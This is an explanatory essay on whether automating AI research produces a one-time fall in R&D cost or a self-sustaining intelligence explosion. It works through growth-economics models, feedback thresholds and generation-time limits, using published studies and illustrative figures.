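# Does automating AI research cause an explosion or a one-time fall in the cost of R&amp;D?

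## What AI research costs, and the two predictions

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and that staff there hand core research tasks to teams of these systems.

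Observers draw two opposite predictions from this change. Some expect automation to lower the cost of each piece of research once, so that progress jumps ahead and then returns to its old pace. Others expect every better system to speed up work on its successor, so that progress keeps accelerating. Governments, companies and the public would have time to adapt to the new systems' abilities after a one-time jump, but might not during a lasting acceleration, because many defences depend on slow physical work. Chan and colleagues point out, for example, that a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

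### The work and its inputs

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research in July 2025. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides this research between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and assemble datasets.

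The jobs are not clearly separated. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, by the AI policy writer Dean Ball, describes most of the work as a grind for small gains in model design, data and tooling that add up to large ones. In his illustration, 800 of a laboratory's 1,000 technical staff do this work and 200 look for wholly new approaches. Some tasks are neither science nor coding. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers, which an AI system may not be able to do for some time.

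*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how human researchers, AI labour and experiment compute produce better algorithms. Experiment compute is the computing power that laboratories use to try out ideas. AI labour runs on inference compute, the computing power that trained systems need to operate. "Research effort" is the combined amount of human labour, AI labour and experiments. Developers then combine the algorithms with training compute and data to produce a finished AI model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves.

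Outsiders know little about how companies divide their spending among these inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, and that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, with final training runs using only 10 per cent. They found no data on the inference compute that goes into research. This gap matters because AI systems need inference compute to do research. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), imagine an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. The number of copies a company can run is then its inference compute, multiplied by the quality of its algorithms and divided by the compute that one copy needs. Doubling the quality of the algorithms therefore doubles the number of copies the company can run on the same chips.

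### The price of effort and the price of progress

The cost of a unit of research effort can fall while the cost of the next doubling in performance rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a unit of effort (a few days of a researcher's time and the experiments that go with it) costs $10,000, and the next doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1,000 units. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year would achieve that doubling in a year. Suppose also that ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes one and a half times as much effort as the one before.

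Now AI takes over four-fifths of the work at negligible cost. The unit price drops to $2,000, and the next doubling takes 2.4 months instead of twelve. But the following two doublings need 1,500 and 2,250 units. The fifth needs just over 5,000, so it again takes about a year, even though each unit still costs a fifth of its original price.

What happens to the unit price after that first drop separates the possible outcomes:

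- In a one-time cost reduction, the price falls to $2,000 and stays there, because people still do the remaining fifth of the work.
- In fading feedback, each doubling also improves the AI labour and takes a further fifth off the unit price, which is too little to offset the 50 per cent rise in the effort required.
- In self-sustaining acceleration, each doubling halves the unit price, so the next one arrives sooner even though the laboratory has no more people, chips or money than before.

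| Months needed for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 |
| One-time cost reduction | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| Fading feedback | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The table holds staff, chips and budget fixed, but in the real industry all three have been growing. If they keep growing at the old rate, a one-time cost reduction lifts progress to a higher level, and progress then settles back to its old pace.

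Even a one-time reduction in cost speeds up progress dramatically while it lasts. Five doublings take about thirteen years without automation and under three years with it. Adding feedback that fades shortens this to eighteen months, and someone who saw only those months could easily mistake them for the start of an explosion. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* makes the same point more generally, arguing that a positive feedback loop produces accelerating growth only under certain conditions.

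The size of the jump is a separate question from whether the rate keeps rising afterwards. Ball starts from a yearly efficiency gain of 400 per cent, a figure he takes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and considers how a large automated workforce would change it. The figure might rise only to 480 per cent if people were already finding most of the available gains. It might double to 800 per cent, or reach 4,000 per cent if gains grew in proportion to a tenfold increase in researchers. A laboratory could reach any of these rates and then either stay there or keep speeding up each year.

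The workshop participants added two dynamics that depend on what people still have to do. The first follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that says speeding up part of a process leaves the remaining parts to limit the overall speed. If 80 per cent of the work is automated, research can speed up at most fivefold, and at 95 per cent at most twentyfold, however good the AI becomes at its share. The second is an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps creating a need for new kinds of human contribution. Research might then move very fast with people still central to it.

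Acceleration can also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect it where AI is much better at improving some algorithms than others. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips already reaches 50 per cent of its possible efficiency, automated research can at most double its efficiency.

Self-sustaining acceleration can take different forms. In the table's last row, each wait is a quarter shorter than the one before. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 9.6 months, which mathematicians call finite-time blow-up. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), draws attention to a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. An example would be waits of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, where each wait is 12 months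 divided by its place in the sequence.

### From Good's conjecture to growth models

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. That last step is weak, because better designers produce an explosion only if their ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of the next improvement.

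The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the prospect on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local rise in one AI system's capability, nicknamed "foom" in the debate. Hanson thought improvements would come from many contributors and spread through the economy. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more intelligence a system gains by using its current intelligence to improve itself. Those returns could be small. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argued around the start of 2018 that machine design may well show the diminishing returns familiar from computer chess, which would undercut Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

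Economists joined the debate in 2017, when Philippe Aghion and colleagues derived conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, followed in 2023 with an early formal model of AI progress built around compute. In these models, the explosion that Good considered certain depends on the values of a few parameters.

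Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, which is already happening. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for a process that runs without people. Such a process could occur without acceleration if a fully automated laboratory met steeply diminishing returns.

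"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one definition. Cunningham and colleagues require capabilities to reach infinity in finite time, whereas Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A surge that packed ten years of progress into six months and then levelled off would meet only Chan and colleagues' definition. Below, "explosion" means a self-sustaining acceleration strong enough to compress years of progress into months or less, and "finite-time blow-up" means capabilities reaching infinity in finite time.

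### Who expects what

The pure one-time view is hard to find in print. Toner and colleagues describe some people who come close to it, seeing AI tools as a mundane advance comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives the clearest statement in a proponent's own words. He writes in *Lossy self-improvement* that automated engineering lets laboratories deploy faster and keep their chips busier, and that these gains become "fixed improvements in the rate and scale of experimentation".

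Lambert says this only about infrastructure, however, and sees AI research as a whole as closer to fading feedback. He expects AI systems to go on to run minor experiments and make some design decisions themselves, with growing losses. Similar agents propose similar ideas. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents at once, but few people could think up 300 tasks a day for them. Managers will still fight over compute. He therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

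Lambert had argued in an earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, that progress tracks the growth of compute too closely for a self-fulfilling loop, and that research is too messy for systems trained on narrow signals. He was arguing against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up many times over within a few years. A reader who thinks a rapid explosion likely replied below the essay that the scenario already accounts for the messiness. In it, automating coding gives only a fivefold speed-up (the reader would have said threefold), and the larger speed-ups come once AI systems outperform people at research as a whole, including the messy parts. Much of the dispute is about whether people keep the last fifth of the work, which would cap the saving, or AI systems take that over too, which would remove that particular cap.

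Other sceptics stress different limits. Technologik, in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, accepts that each gain in capability will take less time than the one before, but expects the cost of frontier training and the last 5 per cent of tasks to limit the speed. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the automation start-up Mechanize, told Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away* that the concept of an intelligence explosion is about as useful as calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". He and his co-founder Ege Erdil still expect explosive economic growth, but from complementary changes in many sectors at once rather than from a loop inside AI laboratories.

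Cunningham and colleagues take a position between the two camps. Their rough calculation, like Naam's, puts the loop below the self-sustaining threshold, but closer to it, and with signs that the loop is getting stronger. Two of them, writing for METR, say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Some of the field's best-known figures take an explosion seriously. Chan's co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Davidson. They claim only that an explosion is possible, and they describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. Davidson explains the intuition in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, saying that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations today, whereas a company with AI systems as good as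 those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies.

This camp grew more confident in November 2026. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast that year as in earlier years, and researchers estimated that the use of AI in R&D could account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then shortened its timelines, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but thought that some people were overreacting. The doubled pace is strong evidence that AI already speeds up research, but much weaker evidence about what comes next, because a one-time cost reduction, fading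 feedback and self-sustaining acceleration can all begin with the same jump.

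## Growth models: when cheaper research compounds and when it fades

Whether a jump in progress fades or compounds depends on how research effort responds to what research has already achieved, and growth economists have an equation for that. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe innovation in the whole economy, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

rate of improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

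A is algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold by that measure. L is research effort, which in Jones's own model is the number of researchers.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster a laboratory makes improvements when it applies more effort at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would produce improvements twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. At λ = 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up improvement by about 52 per cent.

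The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The growth rate, meaning the improvement as a share of the existing level, is L^λ divided by A^β. At β = 1.2, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by more than half unless effort rises. If λ = 0.6, a laboratory has to quadruple its effort with every doubling of A to keep growth steady. The returns to research, r, is the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of effort. Here r is 0.5, but these values are only illustrations, and historical estimates of r for AI fall on both sides of 1.

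### A single fall in cost

Suppose a laboratory's workforce doubles every year. With r = 0.5, A then doubles every two years. If AI suddenly cuts the cost per unit of research effort tenfold and the budget stays as planned, the laboratory gets ten times as much effort. A's growth rate rises by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, so A begins to double every six months.

The jump in growth fades because the laboratory now reaches the harder ideas sooner. After a year, growth is about twice its old rate, and after five years it is within roughly a tenth of the old rate. A ends up at about 3.2 times its old path (10^0.5), where the extra difficulty exactly cancels the tenfold effort. At the old pace the laboratory would have needed another 3.3 years to get that far, so the saving leaves it permanently 3.3 years ahead but growing at its old rate.

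Paul Romer's 1990 model amounts to setting β to zero. Ideas never get harder to find relative to the existing stock, the growth rate depends only on effort, and the same tenfold saving quadruples growth permanently. The table compares the two cases. Both start with A doubling every two years, but the workforce is fixed in Romer's case because a growing workforce would accelerate growth even without AI.

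| Years after the tenfold fall in cost | Jones: growth rate, as a multiple of the old rate | Jones: A, as a multiple of its old path | Romer: growth rate, as a multiple of the old rate | Romer: A, as a multiple of its old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 175 |
| Long run | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | no limit |

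Jones's equation fits the historical record better than many rival models do. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the number of researchers grew exponentially through the twentieth century while economic growth stayed roughly constant. Studies of single industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, also find that steady progress takes ever more research. Expecting a single saving to raise the pace of AI research permanently therefore means assuming that AI differs from most other fields.

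### Closing the loop

In both models the size of the workforce has nothing to do with A. Human researchers do not multiply because an algorithm has improved. AI researchers do, since the number of copies that fit on the same chips grows in step with A. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the company's compute is fixed. L is then proportional to A, and A can take its place in the equation:

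rate of improvement in A = A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. Each doubling of A doubles the number of researchers, but keeping growth steady through the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as many. At r = 0.5, four times as many are needed, so growth slows.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 1.2, each doubling of A takes about 1.5 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the next two take about 18 and 28 months. If β is 0.4 and everything else stays the same, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so the first four take 12, 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months.

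The second sequence blows up in finite time, but this takes 7.7 years, and even the tenth doubling takes more than three months. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself for years before it compresses years of progress into months. How soon that happens depends on how fast progress already is when the feedback loop closes, and on how far r exceeds 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the mechanism with AI systems that write research papers. One system writes a paper a month, and after two months its two papers have doubled the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Returns diminish in both cases, because the second doubling takes more papers than the first. Progress slows if the number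 of papers needed for a doubling grows faster than the number of systems, and speeds up if it grows more slowly.

Their calculations leave out duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ to 1. This doesn't change whether progress speeds up or slows down, but it exaggerates how sharply it does so. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last in their version, but only about 20 per cent longer if λ is 0.6.

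Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. If software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research, and r is 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that it improves about thirtyfold within a year before the slowdown becomes severe. If r were exactly 1, growth would be steady. That seems unlikely to happen by chance, although they suggest that people might keep growth close to steady by putting up barriers when progress feels too fast and removing them when it feels too slow.

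The same switch appears in models of the whole economy. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), standard growth models in which ideas get harder to find generally produce explosive growth once an economy can accumulate labour by reinvesting its output. In those models, people are the one input that investment cannot increase, and AI removes that restriction.

### When people keep part of the work

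The derivation above assumes that AI systems do everything. If people keep part of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 1 divided by the share they keep. The limit is five times at 80 per cent automation, ten times at 90 and twenty times at 95. The last few percentage points raise it most, since going from 95 to 99 per cent takes it to a hundred times.

If a laboratory that has automated 80 per cent of its work uses the saving to run five times as many projects in parallel, λ applies, and the growth rate rises by less than if the laboratory finished each project sooner. At λ = 0.6, the growth rate is multiplied by about 2.6.

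*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) adds partial automation to the Jones equation. It treats research as a collection of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, more of a plentiful input does little to make up for a shortage of another, so the scarce input limits total output.

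In that case, automating more tasks once gives a level effect: the stock of ideas ends up higher, but long-run growth returns to its old rate unless β is zero. The gain comes from concentrating the same researchers on fewer tasks. If machines do 80 per cent of the tasks, each remaining task gets five times as many people. This limits the gain to fivefold when research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the limit is 25 under the formula of Aghion and colleagues, because doing more of the automated tasks partly makes up for doing less of the others. For example, a researcher might run a hundred simulations to avoid some of the hard thinking about which one to run.

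At an elasticity of exactly 1, a single step of automation permanently raises the growth rate. Above 1, growth in the model explodes even without any automation, because ordinary investment in machines can then replace researchers. Aghion and colleagues see this as a reason to think the true value is below 1.

A series of one-time savings can look like compounding growth. Suppose that each year AI automates half of the work that people still do, so that the automated share rises from 80 to 90, 95 and 97.5 per cent. The maximum speedup rises from 5 to 10, 20 and 40 times. The effect of each step would fade if it were the last, but together the steps act like a workforce that doubles every year. At r = 0.5, A would then keep doubling every two years with no new hires.

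Aghion and colleagues derive this result for any constant fraction of the remaining tasks. In their simulation for the production of goods, growth settles at a steady rate over the centuries while machines take over almost the whole economy. When automation instead alternates between 30-year bursts and 30-year pauses, growth rises and falls with it. A long run of steady or even rapid progress in AI could therefore come from a series of separate savings that would stop as soon as companies ran out of tasks to automate.

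The model takes the pace of automation as given, which is its main weakness as a guide to AI research, where better systems allow a company to automate the next task. If each doubling of A also halved the share of work left to people, effort would double with every doubling of A, as it does in the closed loop, even though people would always do some of the work. Chan and colleagues cite a model of software and hardware research with a similar implication, in which fast enough automation could set off an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate.

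Complete automation removes the limit. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines do every research task and society keeps investing in more machines, the stock of ideas becomes infinite in finite time whenever β is below 1. Their model has no duplication of effort, so λ is 1 and the condition is again that r exceeds 1. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1 and the automated share stops rising at 99 per cent, the same model produces a large jump followed by a return to the old growth rate.

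### The strength of the whole loop

AI research today is somewhere between the model in which A has no effect on the workforce and the one in which AI systems are the workforce. Cunningham and colleagues cover this middle ground by following a small improvement once round the loop. Say that A rises by 1 per cent. AI capabilities rise by some percentage as a result, and research effort rises by some percentage because of the better AI. Each of these responses is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. The loop sustains acceleration if:

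r × (elasticity of research effort to AI capabilities) × (elasticity of AI capabilities to A) > 1

A 1 per cent rise in A changes the rate of improvement by 1−β per cent directly, through the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries. Better AI adds λ per cent multiplied by the two elasticities. For the growth rate to rise, the two effects must add up to more than 1 per cent, because A is also 1 per cent larger. Subtracting 1−β from both sides and dividing by β gives the condition. If AI does all the research and its labour is proportional to A, the two elasticities multiply to 1, and the test is again whether r exceeds 1.

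Until then, r has to be higher for progress to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each input contributes using a standard result: if a company minimises its costs, the share of its budget spent on an input equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. Suppose AI labour takes 30 per cent of research spending (the real share is not public) and doubles whenever A doubles. The two elasticities then multiply to 0.3, and r would have to exceed 3.3. If r were 1.5, the loop would have a strength of only 0.45, although the same r would be enough for acceleration under full automation.

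As AI labour takes over new tasks, its share of spending tends to rise. But if it becomes very cheap while people and experiments stay scarce, companies spend a growing part of their budgets on those, and AI labour's share falls. Aghion and colleagues describe the same two effects in the economy as a whole, where farming became highly productive and shrank as a share of national income.

A feedback loop with a strength below 1 still does more than a one-time saving, as long as outside inputs keep growing. If staff, chips and other research inputs grow at a constant rate, a strength of 0.45 raises the long-run growth of A to about 1.8 times what it would be without feedback (1/(1−0.45)), and a strength of 0.9 raises it to ten times. Growth settles at the higher rate, then fades if the outside inputs stop growing. A government trying to keep up may find it hard to tell a strength of 0.9 from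 1.1 for quite a while.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives almost the same threshold using the mathematics of stability. His "recursive reproduction number" resembles the one epidemiologists use to judge whether an outbreak will spread. A small gain in AI research ability leads to larger gains in later rounds if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The number is the potential boost from better AI, times the fraction of that boost that reaches the next system, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If his capability scale is the logarithm of A, this is the same product as in the condition above.

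The fraction in the middle is a useful addition because even excellent ideas from an AI system won't improve its successor if reviewers have no time to check them or the company lacks the compute to test them. But people can stay closely involved without weakening the loop much if they evaluate and integrate the AI's work efficiently. A test that measures only what an AI agent can do by itself will miss both effects.

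Burtsev also shows why fast progress is poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Hiring more people or buying more compute speeds up discovery, but it also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and in his basic model the reproduction number does not change. Conversely, a loop that has just crossed the threshold amplifies so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress, especially if each round takes a long time.

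Figures from a single company could also mislead because companies learn from each other. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's published papers, departing staff and shared tools. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three such laboratories that share a lot and work with 20 per cent less effort take 2.8 years to get from his marker for human-level AI to his marker for superintelligence, while laboratories that keep their results to themselves take 6.1 years. The inputs are invented, so these times are not estimates for real companies, but secrecy and openness clearly affect the strength of the loop.

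### Temporary spurts and narrow gains

A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it, and Cunningham and colleagues trace growth spurts to two causes.

AI may be able to improve only some of the components that a training process needs. Suppose a process has two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Halving the compute for that step reduces the total from 100 to 75. The next halving brings it to 62.5, and the one after that to about 56. The total can never fall below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double, however much AI improves its step. As that step shrinks from a half to a third and then a fifth of the total, each further improvement raises overall efficiency by less and so does less to speed up later research. Partial automation has the same limit, with working hours in place of compute. If the improvable step had started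 at 90 per cent of the total, efficiency could have risen up to tenfold.

The other cause is a component that nears its own ceiling, as in the earlier example of chip code. Ceilings differ enormously between components, and the 700-fold fall in the training needed to match GPT-2 shows that some have been far off. It would help to know which kinds of algorithm AI is improving most. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger boosts where ideas are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, than in the design of new model architectures. If they are right, the early gains from automated research will come disproportionately from the parts that are easiest to test, and could be a poor guide to progress on the rest.

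The loop depends only on the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms, while the economy also depends on broad ones, such as dealing with customers or running a hospital ward. Cunningham and colleagues show that narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones accelerating too, if each gain in algorithmic efficiency carries over less and less to broad capabilities.

With the earlier values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the growth rate of A rises by about 15 per cent each time A doubles. Suppose that each doubling also makes broad capabilities 20 per cent less responsive to further gains in A. Growth in broad capabilities would then slow by about 8 per cent per doubling, while the laboratory's own research kept speeding up. A shortage of training data for practical work could have this effect. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, but most jobs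 lack a comparable supply of clear right answers to train on.

Cunningham and colleagues admit that the clean division is a simplification. An acceleration in tasks with easily checked answers would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming. A narrow system could also discover something of general use, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, and its gains would then spread to everything else. The division allows for an explosion in the laboratories that hardly affects the wider economy, but it gives no reason to expect that state to last.

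### Whether the elasticities stay constant

All the worked examples with fixed λ and β assume that the elasticities stay the same as A grows, often by many orders of magnitude. Eth and Davidson cautiously defend a constant r. They argue that researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and that each idea typically improves software by some percentage rather than by a fixed amount. So if a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies over orders of magnitude, each doubling of total work should yield about the same number of doublings in performance.

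Eth and Davidson find some support for the assumption in transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen by a similar percentage with each doubling of cumulative production over several decades. This evidence is indirect, because these experience curves mainly track how much an industry has produced, and much of the learning happens on the factory floor. Eth and Davidson list the assumption among those that could overturn their analysis if wrong.

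r cannot stay constant over a long enough range. Any fixed set of chips must have some best possible performance, where r must reach zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason why this limit should lie just above human level, since humans are presumably only the first species clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. This is a fair argument against assuming a low limit, but it doesn't establish how high the limit is.

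Returns might also worsen well before any such limit. So far, each new generation of chips has let researchers try methods that only work at larger scale and find the easy improvements there. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once there isn't enough compute to exploit them. With fixed compute, capabilities would then stall however good the research became. But they add that perhaps researchers focused on methods for large scales because compute was growing, and would have found others if it had been fixed. This can't be settled from the historical record, because compute has nearly always been growing.

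The other two elasticities in the condition behave differently from r. The response of capabilities to better algorithms looks fairly stable, judging by a proxy. Scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen in nearly a straight line as training compute multiplied. The response of research effort to better AI has almost certainly risen. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use to researchers. The loop may therefore strengthen as AI takes on more of the work, then weaken as the remaining improvements get harder.

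Burtsev simulates this sequence. Capability runs from 0 today to a ceiling of 1, with human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The fraction of AI's contribution that reaches the next system starts at one half and rises towards 1. Research gets harder without limit as capability nears the ceiling. The scenarios differ only in how strongly better AI boosts research.

| Feedback from AI to research | Highest reproduction number reached | Years to human-level marker | Years to superintelligence marker | Years between the two |
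|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys, and no data yet determine the strength of the feedback or the position of the ceiling, so the dates are not forecasts. The simulation does show that the outcomes lie on a continuum. Weak feedback never comes near the threshold but still brings the second marker forward by 22 years. Moderate feedback barely crosses the threshold and drops below it again well before human-level AI, but the lead it gained remains. Very strong feedback compresses 72 years of progress into about six months, an explosion by any ordinary standard, and then the reproduction number collapses as progress nears the ceiling.

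Burtsev treats the ceiling as specific to one research paradigm, so a new architecture or training method could raise it and lift the reproduction number above 1 again. AI research might then accelerate in several bursts, with slower stretches between them.

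## How delays limit the loop

The growth equations so far contain no delay. In them, as soon as an algorithm improves, the same chips run more AI researchers, who immediately start on the next improvement. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, train a new system, test it and put it to work before research speeds up. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that a finite-time blow-up is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

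### Growth in steps

Ord compares the loop to feedback between a microphone and a speaker 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each louder sound has to reach the microphone before the system can amplify it again. These steps are short enough that a continuous equation describes the result well, but in AI research a step can last months or years.

Suppose each generation in a loop adds A² to A, starting from A = 1. If A grew continuously at a rate of A² per six months, it would reach infinity after six months. If a new system instead arrives every six months, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two and a half years, about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date because only finitely many generations come before it, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of any loop whose generation time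 never falls below some minimum, however short.

In Jones-type equations, where the rate of improvement is proportional to a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. This cannot happen when the generation time is fixed, so Ord regards growth that is faster than exponential but never blows up in this way as the normal case for a strong feedback loop.

Ord uses r for the power itself, 1 + λ − β, whereas here r is the returns to research, λ/β. Both pass 1 where λ equals β, but other values can't be compared directly. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, Ord's r is 1.2 and the r used here is 1.5.

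### When generations get shorter

A blow-up requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. This would happen if each generation took a quarter less time than the last, as in the first worked example of self-sustaining acceleration. If the nth generation takes 12/n months instead, the times also shrink towards zero (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), but too slowly for a blow-up. The first hundred generations take just over five years and the first million just over fourteen, and the total grows without limit.

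By Ord's theorem, A blows up if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains in A have an infinite sum. If generation times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, A does not blow up, however large the gain in each generation.

Two of his examples show how sharp the line is. Both start here from A = 1, with a first generation of 12 months:

| Length of the nth generation | Effect of the nth generation | A after about 25 months | Blow-up? |
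|---|---|---|---|
| 12/n months | Multiplies A by 2 to the power A | A number with 620 digits | Never |
| 12/n^1.01 months | Adds 1/n to A | About 3 | After about a century |

A society would have far more to fear from the loop that never blows up.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built a model of shrinking delays. He imagined AI systems taking over the work behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing speed. Each doubling makes the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and in the model computing speed becomes infinite after four years. This result depends entirely on the shrinking delays, because if each doubling still took two years, speed would only quadruple in that time.

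The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that a blow-up doesn't require the machines to improve exponentially. It still happens if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, which gives waits of 24, 6, 2.7, 1.5 months and so on, but not if that generation is only n times as fast.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero in practice. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, within seconds. But scaffolding accounts for only a small part of a system's research ability, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Designing better pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades.

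The earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, where A first doubles in a year and blows up after 7.7 years, shows the effect of a minimum generation time. Suppose no generation can take less than three months. The first ten doublings each take longer than that, so the continuous equation is still a rough guide for nearly six years, by which time A has already risen a thousandfold. The equation then predicts infinitely many doublings in the remaining 23 months, but only seven generations can fit in that time.

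Burtsev finds a similar limit in his own model. The delay doesn't affect whether the loop amplifies a gain, which still depends on whether the reproduction number exceeds 1. But however much research effort a laboratory adds, a small gain can grow at most by a factor equal to the reproduction number in each cycle. If a cycle takes six months, a gain can double every six months with a reproduction number of 2, but takes more than three and a half years to double with a number of 1.1.

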